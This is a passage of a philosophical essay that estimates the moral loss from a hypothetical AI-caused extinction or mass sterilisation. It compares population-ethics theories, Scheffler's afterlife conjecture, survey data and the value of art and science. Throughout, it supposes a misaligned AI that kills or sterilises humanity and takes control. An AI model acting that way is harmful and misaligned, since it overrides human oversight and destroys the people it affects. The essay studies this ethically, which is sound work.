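*Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that his defence rests on three conceptual errors, one of them an equivocation over reasons to bring about valuable states of affairs. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find it more plausible than earlier accounts but also criticise it, noting that the conditional principle needs two further rules of inference to yield both halves of the asymmetry. The comparison with promises also seems weaker for good lives than for bad ones. Keeping a promise often does little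 more than prevent a disappointment that the promise made possible. But a good life contains friendship, discovery and pleasure, which seem worth having in a way that kept promises aren't.

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a similar asymmetry by distinguishing what a reason can require from what it can permit. The suffering in a life can require us not to create it, while the happiness in it can only permit us to create it despite the suffering. This explains why parents may have children who will sometimes suffer, and why they needn't have any.

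Frick also mentions a weaker asymmetry, on which we have some reason to create happy people, but much less than we have to give the same benefit to people who already exist. This view is close to McMahan's, and it gives Sam's life a weight between zero and 50.

### One catastrophe under four theories

Suppose an AI kills 8.2 billion people and prevents 30 billion births, slightly more than the 26 billion in the low-fertility projection. Suppose also that each unlived life would have scored 50 points, and that each person killed loses half a life, or 25 points. For the weak asymmetry, assume an unlived life counts a tenth as much as on the total view.

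| Theory | Weight of one unlived life | Loss from deaths | Loss from unlived lives | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 50 | 205 billion | 1,500 billion | 1,705 billion |
| Critical level of 20 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 205 billion | 900 billion | 1,105 billion |
| Weak asymmetry | 5 | 205 billion | 150 billion | 355 billion |
| Neutrality | 0 | 205 billion | 0 | 205 billion |

The largest total is about eight times the smallest. Unlived lives outweigh deaths if each unlived life counts for more than about 7 points (205 ÷ 30), or 14% of its full value. So with 30 billion future people, someone could give unlived lives some weight and still care mostly about the deaths.

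The position that deaths outweigh unlived lives is very hard to hold with Newberry's count of 100 trillion future lives. Each unlived life would have to count for less than about 0.002 points, one 24,000th of its full value.

### Whether future lives would be good

The table assumes that future lives would be good. If they were bad on average, the total view implies that extinction would prevent a loss. Surveys give some reason for optimism about human lives. In one that Mogensen cites, 84% of people worldwide called themselves very happy or quite happy, though people may exaggerate how happy they are.

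Even in a mostly happy future, some people would have terrible lives. Critics of the procreation asymmetry therefore say that it makes extinction desirable, a problem that Karnofsky's non-utilitarian also faced. Mogensen thinks they are mistaken. They assume that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad, and anyone who accepts greedy neutrality rejects this assumption. If a happy life can cancel out Ida's loss, it may also cancel out somebody else's misery, in which case the asymmetry doesn't imply that extinction would be better. But this defence depends on greedy neutrality, which many people will find odd.

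Animals make it harder to determine whether the sign is positive or negative. American farms raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, more than the world's human population at the time. One author whom Mogensen quotes says these chickens have the most wretched lives of all farm animals, and another describes the breast blisters and sores that many of them get from lying in dirty litter. But two agricultural economists conclude that these farms don't cause suffering on a large scale, noting that the birds have plenty of food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter.

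A small difference in how bad these lives are can greatly change the total. Nine billion chickens a year is about 30 for each American, or 2,400 over an 80-year life. If each chicken's life scored −0.02, those 2,400 lives would total −48 and cancel almost all of the 50 points in a good human life. On the two-score version of the total view, however, the best human lives might outweigh any number of lives that are only slightly worse than no life at all. Future people might stop farming animals this way, or they might farm many more of them.

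Wild animals could push the estimate in either direction. Populations of land vertebrates have fallen by 28% on average over about forty years. If those animals' lives are worth living, this decline counts against humanity on the total view. If the critical level is 20, most wild animals' lives would fall below it even if they were mildly good, so having fewer wild animals would be an improvement. Mogensen calls this implication astonishing. The effect on wild animals also depends on how humans go extinct. A human pandemic would not kill off most other species, but an AI that boiled the oceans would kill wild animals too.

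Someone can also expect the future to be good on average and still fear it. Mogensen discusses a model by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew in which humanity, if it survives, has:

- a 1 in 100,000 chance of a long, flourishing future worth 10¹⁹
- a 1 in 10 million chance of a long, miserable future worth −10¹⁹
- otherwise, for the most part, a mediocre future worth 10¹¹.

Multiplying values by probabilities gives survival an expected value of about +10¹⁴, much higher than extinction's value of 10⁴ in the model. But suppose we are cautious and square the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome, which gives more weight to bad results. The flourishing future then contributes only 10⁹, while the miserable one contributes about −2 × 10¹². Survival now has a negative value, so a cautious person should prefer extinction.

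Mogensen replies that extinction isn't a safe option either. If a misaligned AI kills everyone, it may then control this region of the universe, and its values are harder to predict than ours. The argument for extinction works only if extinction has a known and roughly neutral result, and extinction caused by AI is one of the cases where that is least likely.

### When you aren't sure which theory is right

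Few people are certain of any of these theories. Greaves and Ord think that picking the most plausible one and ignoring the rest works badly when confidence is spread across many theories. Someone whose preferred theory has only a 10% chance of being right might choose an option that is wrong according to all the others.

They prefer to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind, by multiplying the loss under each theory by the probability that the theory is true. For someone who gives the total view a 10% chance and neutrality 90%, the catastrophe in the table has an expected loss of

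0.1 × 1,705 billion + 0.9 × 205 billion = 355 billion points.

Being 10% confident that unlived lives count in full gives the same expected loss as the weak asymmetry, under which each unlived life counts for a tenth as much.

If there are enough future people, even a small probability that the total view is correct can decide whether a sacrifice for them is worthwhile. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect another million years with 7 billion people per century, or 70 trillion future lives, and that the present generation could cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. On the total view, this saves the equivalent of 700 million lives and gives up the equivalent of 7 million, a net gain of 693 million. On a view that counts only existing people, it is a net loss of roughly 7 million. The gain is 99 times the loss,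 so the sacrifice is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the total view is at least about 1% as likely as the other view.

This calculation needs a common unit, and the theories don't provide one. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare level 50 with sixteen people at level 25. The first group's average welfare is 25 points higher, and the second group's total is 200 points higher. If the average and total views are equally likely to be right, the second group seems better. But multiplying all the average view's scores by a million would change none of that view's rankings, and the first group would then rank higher overall.

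The total view and a view that counts only existing people both value a year of good life for someone already alive, so a natural way to compare them is to give that year the same score on each. This makes the ratio 99 to 1. Other philosophers would rescale the theories to give each equal influence. In a choice between two options, one way of rescaling makes the stakes the same on every theory, so the option favored by theories with more total probability wins, however many future people there are.

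A larger number of future lives doesn't always strengthen the case for survival. A probability spread over several critical levels works like a single level at their average, so someone who thinks levels of zero and 40 equally likely should act as if the level were 20. If future lives would score only 15, each one would lower the total, and a very large future would be something to avoid. On a theory that counts only miserable lives, with no greedy neutrality to cancel the misery, the stakes also grow with the population. But if one future life in a hundred scored −50 and the rest scored 50, the net value of those hundred lives would be 4,900 on the total view and −50 on the misery-only theory. Using the common unit, the misery-only theory would have to be about 98 times as likely as the total view to outweigh it.

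Some people will take this as a reason to reject averaging across moral theories. With 100 trillion future lives, someone who is 99% sure that unlived lives count for nothing, and gives the total view the other 1%, would still find that unlived lives make up more than 99% of the expected loss. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who see such results as evidence against averaging. An estimate can avoid depending on the average by giving the loss under each theory separately, along with that theory's probability. Readers can then see how much of the average comes from a theory they think is probably false.

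## Counting what living people lose when no generation follows them

Suppose an AI takes control at the end of 2029, sterilises everyone and otherwise leaves people alone. The eight billion people still alive would lose a great deal, even though nobody dies early and even if we accept Narveson's neutrality and give the unlived lives a weight of zero. Many of them want children and could not have them. All of them would live among fewer and fewer younger people, and much of their work would no longer benefit anyone.

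The harms to living people when no generation follows them count even on a strict person-affecting view, because those people exist. An equivalence theorist can count these harms too, as part of the suffering involved in going extinct.

### Children already alive, and people who want children

If an AI kills everyone, children would lose the most years per person. At about 130 million births a year, roughly 2 billion people are now under 15. If they have 66 years left on average, they would lose 132 billion life-years. The whole population has perhaps 40 years left on average, or 328 billion life-years. Children would therefore be about a quarter of the victims and suffer about two-fifths of the loss, before any discount for their weak ties to their own futures.

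If the AI only stops births, children lose no years of life but face the hardest old age. One-year-old Ida would be among the youngest people on Earth for the rest of her life. When she turned 80, around 2108, almost everyone else alive would be at least 78, and somebody would still have to grow food and nurse the sick. Machines might do it, but then the last generation would depend entirely on the system that had sterilised it. P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992) is set in an infertile world. Hiller (2023) points out in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that part of the social breakdown in the novel comes from people hoarding goods because no younger generation will look after them.

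Timmerman notes in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that universal infertility deprives people who hoped to be parents of an experience they could still have had if the world were going to end just after their deaths. About half the world's population is under 31, so roughly 4 billion people have most or all of their childbearing years ahead of them. Not all of them want children, and many childless people have excellent lives. If 3 billion of them each lost 2 points from a life that would otherwise score 50, the total loss would be 6 billion points. The losses of older people who hoped for grandchildren would add to that.

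This loss shouldn't be counted separately when the AI kills the would-be parents. If a thirty-year-old woman would have raised a daughter, the joy of raising her is already part of the life the woman loses by dying. The loss should be added only when people live on without the children they wanted, for example because an AI has sterilised them or keeps the human population small.

### Scheffler's two cases

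In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people who don't want children also depend on there being a next generation. He uses "afterlife" to mean other people living on after one's own death, and he gives two imaginary cases to illustrate how much their survival matters to us.

In one of Scheffler's thought experiments, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to this because they wouldn't be alive to see it. If he is right, people care about things other than their own experiences. He also doubts that many would weigh the joy the asteroid would end against the misery it would end before deciding whether to be upset.

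But the asteroid would kill everyone you love who had outlived you, and horror at that could hide any other reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to James's infertile world, where no baby has been born for more than 25 years but everyone can live a normal lifespan. He still finds it plausible that such a world would be full of "apathy, anomie, and despair". In the novel, even sex loses its appeal, and the British government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in case fertility returns.

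Scheffler's main example of an activity that would suffer is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its value lies in the patients it would help over many years. Researchers work on it even though they may die before it succeeds, but many might stop if they knew those patients would never exist. Much the same applies to reforming an institution or protecting the environment. Novelists write with readers in mind, some of them not yet born. People who keep up a tradition want someone to hand it on to, partly because they want what they value to last.

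Scheffler is more tentative about pleasures such as reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal. These seem good whatever happens later, but he thinks our idea of a good life may assume that the life has a place in a continuing human history. If so, we can't be sure that these pleasures would be as rewarding without that history.

He predicts that people who knew humanity was about to end would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about how they went. He calls this the *afterlife conjecture*, and admits that it is speculation and that a novelist's imagination doesn't prove it. If the conjecture is true, a takeover that only stopped births would damage billions of lives for decades.

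### Whether people would get over it

The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks they should recover. Her reply was published in the same book as Scheffler's lectures. *Death and the Afterlife*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes their disagreement over Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day fall apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy would have had a point if the end were only about eighty years away. Wolf thinks there would still be plenty of time and reason to do some useful homework. The news would be disorienting at first, but she sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it" and go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping each other.

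Wolf's argument is mainly about how people ought to react. An estimate of suffering also has to account for how they would react, because people who despair without good reason still suffer.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied to Scheffler that many activities don't need a future to be worthwhile. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, quotes Frankfurt's view that painting a marvellous picture or writing a string quartet could be enormously satisfying even if doomsday would leave nobody to admire it. Altshuler answers by imagining Frankfurt stranded with a quill and a scroll on an island that the sea will swallow shortly after his death, before anyone can find it. Altshuler thinks most of us wouldn't write a reply to Scheffler in that situation, because even work that we find valuable in itself takes effort, and an audience is part of what makes the effort rewarding.

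But the island has no living readers either, as Altshuler recognises, whereas a writer in an infertile world would have billions for decades. He suggests that artists also want approval to last, because otherwise they can't tell good work from a passing fad. That may be true of some artists, but it seems a weak reason to expect most to stop making art.

Timmerman thinks most people wouldn't lose much of what they do, because careers and hobbies usually aim to affect people who are already alive. He imagines an artist who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition when she learns that everyone is infertile. The same guests will admire the sculpture just as much, and it was always going to melt by dawn, so he sees no reason for her to think it less worthwhile. People whose projects did depend on later generations could find equally meaningful ones. A cancer researcher, for example,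 might move to treating today's patients. Timmerman still thinks it could be appropriate to lament that nobody will come after us, even if no living person's life is worse overall.

His argument assumes that people keep meeting their obligations and that society holds together. Both might be hard with a shrinking workforce and no children to plan for, although capable machines would make them easier. Even if both hold, people who wanted to be parents would still suffer a loss, because other pursuits are a poor substitute for having a child.

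### Whether successors matter more than our own survival

Scheffler's stronger conclusion from the infertile world is that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. He reasons that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon and most people carry on without treating this as a crisis, whereas the end of births would be a catastrophe.

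Hiller shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose someone crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples is no disaster while the oranges last, but losing the oranges as well is fatal. That doesn't make oranges more valuable, because losing the apples would have been fatal if the oranges had gone first. In James's world, people face their own deaths and also have no successors. A fair test would also need a world in which people alive now lived on indefinitely but nobody new was born. Hiller suspects that many people, if not most, would prefer that world to the usual one, though he says this is a question for social scientists.

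Altshuler adds that people chose their projects knowing they would die. Since nobody can finish much in one lifetime, it makes sense to take up work that others can continue. To compare the two losses fairly, we would have to imagine people who had always believed they were immortal and then learned they would die. Their projects might collapse too. Scheffler anticipates part of this objection and replies that the despair wouldn't come only from dashed expectations. He thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation might never gain confidence in what they did.

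These criticisms are compatible with a large loss to the living, but they weaken any argument that it must be larger than the loss of everyone's lives. Frankfurt also suggests that natural selection may be enough to explain why we want the species to continue. That might make the desire less altruistic than Scheffler believes, but people would still suffer if it were frustrated.

A further difficulty is that humanity will end some day whatever AI does. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston compares Scheffler's picture to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. If each generation needs the next one to give its activities value, the last generation's activities have no value, and so neither do those of any generation before it. Scheffler could reply that only a nearby end undermines what we do. If so, AI causes this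 kind of loss by bringing the end close enough for people to foresee, when they would otherwise have assumed it was far away. Some later generation might have faced the same loss anyway, so an estimate that covers future people should subtract that generation's loss.

### Dying last

Scheffler helps to explain Torres's claim that dying in an extinction would be worse than dying in another disaster. When people we love outlive us, we can picture a future in which they remember us, so death is less like vanishing and more "like a party one had to leave early". Someone who knows that everybody is about to die cannot picture such a future.

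Writers have made similar claims since at least Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague leaves one man alone in the world. Even Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, worries about the last people. He suggests that creating some new people might be justified if it let humanity shrink in stages and made the final generation less miserable.

How much this suffering adds to the loss depends on how long people know what is coming. An AI that killed everyone in their sleep would cause none. Suppose instead that people had a year's warning, and that the year was as bad as an ordinary year is good. If 80 good years are worth 50 points, an ordinary year is worth 0.625. The year of warning would be worth -0.625, so each person would lose 1.25 points. For 8.2 billion people that is about 10 billion points, or 5% of the 205 billion lost through their deaths. The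 suffering would have to be much longer or more intense to matter as much as the deaths.

A takeover that only ended births could make people unhappy for the rest of their lives. If people have an average of 25 points of life left and lose half of them to despair, as the bleakest version of Scheffler's conjecture might imply, the total loss is about 100 billion points. If Wolf and Timmerman are right and most people recover, the loss might be little more than the 6 billion points lost by would-be parents. Nobody has measured either figure, but both are above the zero that a quick application of neutrality would give.

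### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested a version of Parfit's comparison on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Their main experiment then tested whether people found extinction *uniquely* bad, meaning much worse than a catastrophe humanity could recover from.

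The researchers asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. They then asked participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Measured only by deaths, the first difference is four times as large as the second.

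Other groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third group read a reminder that survivors could go on to a long future, and a fourth read that humanity would recover and enjoy a future better than today "in every conceivable way". The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the percentage who thought the step to 100% was greater.

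| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation instead of killing | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| A very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

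Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues think participants focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This might mean that deliberation favours Parfit's view, or only that different kinds of people give different answers.

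The sterilisation version is the closest to a scenario in which AI stops births. Nobody dies in it, yet 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans thought the step from 0% to 80% was greater than the step from 80% to 100%. This makes sense if they were thinking of would-be parents, because the first step takes the chance of children away from four times as many people. It also suggests that most of them gave less weight to the lack of any next generation than to the loss to would-be parents. In the American sample, the difference between responses to the sterilisation and killing versions was small enough to be due to chance.

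The high figures for a very good future are harder to interpret. In that version, participants read that humanity would fully recover from the 80% catastrophe and that the future would have no war, crime or depression. They also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Any of these details could have changed their answers, and some participants may have been thinking about the loss of culture, so the result doesn't show that 77% of people would give unlived lives great weight.

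### Later surveys, and extinction caused by AI

More recent surveys find slightly less agreement that extinction would be bad at all. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report that 69% of 185 Americans, 70% of 143 Chinese participants and 66% of another 251 Americans called extinction within the next century bad. Between 7% and 9% called it good. The rest chose "neither", an option the 2019 survey didn't offer, which may explain the lower figures. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they still considered a painless one bad.

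People can think extinction would be bad without making its prevention their top priority. In one sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight goals, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and their median threshold for making prevention the top priority was 30%. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%.

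Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities. They asked some participants to think first about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median probability at which participants would make preventing human extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how they divided resources between extinction and other problems. A 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by consequences had no effect on priorities, though it lowered participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. People may hold fairly fixed priorities and give the probabilities separately, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how much they think is at stake.

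Neither set of experiments tested whether participants considered extinction by AI worse than extinction by other means. Schubert and colleagues left the cause of the catastrophe unspecified, and Coleman and colleagues mentioned AI only as one example among several. Coleman and colleagues collected their data from 2022 to 2024, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of participants in AIMS, a survey of attitudes to AI, agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", while 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the median of 5% for extinction from all causes. The AIMS statement set no deadline, and agreeing with a statement takes less thought than giving a probability, so the 47.9% probably overstates how many people seriously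 expect to die this way.

### Fear of AI and decisions to have children

Scheffler's conjecture implies that an expected extinction could reduce births before it happens. He doubts that people would be as keen to have children if they knew the children would die within thirty days of their parents' deaths. If he is right, fear of an AI takeover could lead some couples to have fewer children even if none happens.

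The AIMS result doesn't test whether fear of extinction leads people to have fewer children, because someone can agree that AI is likely to cause extinction and still have three children. Stories about couples who decided against a baby because of AI could show that the motive exists, but not how common it is. Surveys could show how often people give AI as a reason, though many of them would probably have other reasons too, such as the cost of housing. If births fell, it would be hard to separate the effect of fear of extinction from that of worries about jobs, or of other ways AI might make people less likely to start families.

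Unlike the parents in Scheffler's scenario, real parents aren't certain that the end is coming. Suppose a couple think there is a 5% chance that AI will kill their child at 20, and that the child will otherwise live to 80. The child's expected lifespan is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20, or 77 years. Even if the chance were 50%, it would be 50 years, which is longer than the world's average life expectancy in 1950. The couple could still decide that they couldn't bear the risk, but their child's expected lifespan alone would not be an obvious reason to stay childless.

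If fear of AI prevented 1% of births, about 1.3 million fewer children would be born each year. The people who gave up having those children would suffer that loss whether or not AI ever took over, so the estimate should include it without multiplying it by the probability of a takeover.

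## Judging the loss of art, discovery and unfinished work

Many people think that art and knowledge are valuable for their own sake, so that losing them would make extinction worse even after we had counted the wellbeing lost through deaths, unlived lives and the despair of a last generation. Extinction would leave existing paintings and books without an audience, prevent any new ones and halt projects, such as physics, that take many generations. Some reasons for caring about an old painting don't apply to one that nobody ever paints, so these losses need to be judged separately.

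### Paintings with nobody to look at them

Lionel Verney, the survivor in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, lists what was lost with humanity, including science, poetry, sculpture, music, theatre and laughter. He says the list shows "how supremely great man was". Laughter would end with the last person, but statues and books would last until damp or fire destroyed them. An AI that kept digital copies might preserve a novel for longer than any library has.

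It is unclear whether a novel would be worth anything if nobody ever read it. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine a beautiful world and a filthy one, neither of which anyone would ever see. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. An example in Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) suggests the opposite. People could form a chain of lights across the Earth in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, but nobody will ever see it from there, and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. Knutzen thinks this would be pointless, which seems right.

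In a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Richard Routley, the last person on Earth cuts down a tree for no good reason. Most people think this would be wrong, and burning a Rembrandt seems at least as bad. But we may be reacting to the person's contempt rather than to the loss. If lightning burned down a museum a day after the last person died, it would be much harder to say that anything had got worse.

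Scheffler thinks that valuing something is closely connected to wanting it to last. Part of what shocks us about extinction, in his view, is how much of what we value would disappear with us, from singing and dancing to friendships and jokes. That explains the shock, but it doesn't show that a painting would be worth anything if it survived with no one to see it. Someone who loves a café wants people to keep going there, and preserving the empty building wouldn't satisfy that wish.

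The philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear weapons, thought the dead would die a "second death" if humanity went extinct, because with nobody to remember them everything would be "as if they had never been". But about 120 billion people have been born so far, and nearly all of those who have died are already forgotten, so by this standard most of the dead have already died a second time. Extinction also would not change the fact that they lived.

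Human extinction could make some of what past people did less worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong the people who sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for posterity. Nagel's example of a man harmed by a betrayal he never discovers gives this some support, though that man is still alive. But a soldier who died in 1944 to free a country did free it, and extinction in 2029 wouldn't cancel the 85 years of freedom in between. If the dead lose anything, they probably lose much less than the living.

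### Counting the books nobody will write

One way to measure the unmade works is to project current output. A commonly quoted figure for books, put together from national counts made in different years, is about 2.2 million titles a year worldwide. If people would otherwise have kept up this rate for a century, extinction would prevent

2.2 million × 100 = 220 million titles.

Losing a century of new books would mean losing about 220 million titles, more than the roughly 130 million different books that Google estimated existed in 2010. At a 2.5% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 5.5 million titles.

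This total is a poor measure of the loss, because the 2.2 million titles include new editions, exam guides and manuals, and readers forget most of the rest within a few years. If one title in 10,000 still has readers a century later, the loss is 22,000 lasting books, and if one in a million does, it is 220. Nobody knows which is closer. The publication rate wouldn't stay constant either, because AI can already write books faster than people can read them. An AI that killed everyone could soon generate as many titles as were lost, so the number of titles can't be what matters.

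Counting theorems has the same problem. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) tries to state what mathematicians want from solving problems. He starts with "as many solutions as possible", which would reward wrong proofs. Verifying the proofs isn't enough, because a machine could produce a correct proof that nobody understands. He ends up with five stages, in which mathematicians must also explain the proof clearly, accept it and work it into the theory that students learn. He quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians aren't trying to meet "some abstract production quota".

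Nobody can say which works would be missing. If Jane Austen had died at ten, no reader today would know that *Emma* was missing. We can say only that some of the lost works would probably have been as good as the best we have.

Discoveries are easier to replace than novels. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), an essay about AI and mathematics, Timothy Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and eventually reached a row in which every number was the same:

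- 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- 7, 19, 37, 61
- 12, 18, 24
- 6, 6

If one mathematician missed a discovery, someone else would make it sooner or later, but nobody except Jane Austen would have written *Emma*. So an AI takeover that killed half of humanity might prevent half of the next century's great novels from being written but only delay its physics, while extinction would end both.

### Counting a symphony and its listeners

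Suppose 5 of the 50 points in Sam's life would have come from music, books and satisfied curiosity. Across 30 billion lives like his, that makes 150 billion points, which are already included in the total view's 1,500 billion for unlived lives. Adding another 150 billion for "culture" would count the same enjoyment twice. Under Narveson's neutrality, Sam's enjoyment of music counts for nothing, like the rest of his life, even if it is relabelled as the value of music.

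We can test whether culture has value beyond its effect on wellbeing by imagining that everyone's wellbeing stays fixed. Knutzen applies this test to science. He thinks it would be meaningful for future people to find a single theory of all physical forces, or to learn how common intelligent life is in the universe, even if further progress made them no better off.

He also imagines two futures with the same average wellbeing. In one, humanity lasts a long time but achieves little culturally. In the other, it dies out sooner but reaches its full cultural potential. The longer future has more total wellbeing, so anyone drawn to the shorter one seems to value culture for more than the wellbeing it brings. This preference is weak evidence that culture has final value, because it is hard to imagine a brilliant civilisation without also imagining its people as happier.

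### Unfinished business

In 1978, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, but he still wanted humanity to continue. He felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it had been exciting and some of its long endeavours weren't complete. He regarded this as a personal preference, not a principle that other people had to accept. Parfit's believers in the "ideal goods" go further, thinking that the loss of future art and science would be terrible.

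Knutzen tries to justify Bennett's preference by distinguishing projects that have a goal from those that don't. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so people can get closer to completing it. He assumes art has no such goal, and repeats the story that Picasso visited the Lascaux cave paintings and said, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." On this view, more art might be good but wouldn't complete anything, so extinction would leave physics unfinished but not painting.

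Parfit's ideal goods also include progress towards a just world, but Knutzen doesn't accept this as a reason for humanity to continue. He thinks justice gives us a reason to make institutions fair if people go on living, but not to make sure that they do. (Frick similarly argues that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existing.) But finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason to keep going, even if feeding the hungry is more urgent.

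A project can be finished after the people who started it have died. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory even though they are dead when the last one crosses the line.

The value of finishing a project has a limit, so the loss from unfinished projects, unlike the loss of happiness, doesn't keep growing with the number of future lives. If physics needed another 500 years, the loss from abandoning it would be about the same whether humanity would have lasted a thousand years or a million. Unfinished projects hardly affect the estimate for someone who accepts the total view and expects 100 trillion future lives, but they could account for most of the loss from extinction, beyond the deaths and suffering, for someone who gives unlived lives no weight.

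Knutzen accepts that completing a worthless project has no value, so the value of completing the project of understanding nature must come from the understanding itself. But people already have some of that understanding, and losing the rest might not be a disaster. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, doubts the comparison between humanity's history and a meaningful life. If the comparison holds, he argues, it gives us substantially different reasons to prevent extinction from the ones Knutzen describes. A person's life can be meaningful even if they leave a novel unfinished.

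The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. If he is right, much of what seems bad about leaving work unfinished is a loss to those people. That loss would already be part of the despair that Scheffler predicts for a last generation, so adding it under science would count it twice.

### Whether humanity has final value

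Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, instead argues that humanity itself is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a natural wonder is, and that the right response is to try to preserve it. He can therefore oppose extinction without wanting there to be as many happy people as possible.

It isn't obvious what would have to survive. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means, suggests that most people use it for something more like a corporation, which exists independently of its current members, than for just everyone now alive. If so, a few thousand survivors might be enough to preserve humanity. But Frick wants humanity to flourish, not just to "grimly soldier on", so a small population in zoo-like conditions would probably preserve little of what he values.

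In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) objects that nobody can give a good reason for assigning this value any particular weight. He imagines a future of 1,000 people whose lives are all barely worth living, at 1 point each, and changes them one at a time into lives barely not worth living, at −1. At the start, survival is better than extinction. By the end, Fanciullo expects even Frick to prefer extinction, so the answer must change somewhere in between.

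If humanity's final value is 100 points, survival stops being better than extinction when 550 lives are bad and 450 are good, because total wellbeing is then −100. But it's unclear why the value should be 100 rather than 10 or 500. Frick could reply that humanity has final value only if total wellbeing isn't negative. Final value would then decide between survival and extinction only when total wellbeing was exactly zero, which Fanciullo thinks is a tiny role for something supposedly so important. Another reply is that when total wellbeing is slightly negative, survival and extinction can't be ranked precisely. But survival would still become clearly worse at some point, and there would be no good reason to put that point in one place rather than another.

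Other values raise the same difficulty. Nobody can say exactly how much pain outweighs a friendship, for example, but we don't conclude that friendship is worthless. Even if a value rarely decides whether survival is better than extinction, it can affect how much better survival is, and an expected loss depends on that difference. Fanciullo is still right that nobody has a principled figure.

If unlived lives count for nothing and we set aside the despair of the last people, Parfit's ranking of the 99% and 100% wars holds only if the end of art, science and humanity itself would be worse than 7.84 billion deaths. Few people would let a city's inhabitants die to save its museums, and it is hard to see all future art and science as worth more than the lives of nearly everyone alive. Someone who accepts neutrality should therefore probably reject Parfit's ranking, but could still think a slow,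 voluntary extinction would be a great loss.

### When AI makes the discoveries

An AI that killed everyone might continue doing science, since better physics helps with almost any goal, but it would have less use for music. Mathematicians faced a milder version of this situation in 2026, when AI began to solve their hardest problems while people were still in charge.

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that it appeared about a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.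 In the past, solving a famous problem usually took new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that AI companies will announce results too fast for anyone to do that work, and that without it the ideas "would never become fully alive".

Whether AI can replace human mathematicians depends partly on whether mathematics is valuable for its results, for the achievement of reaching them, or for people's appreciation of them.

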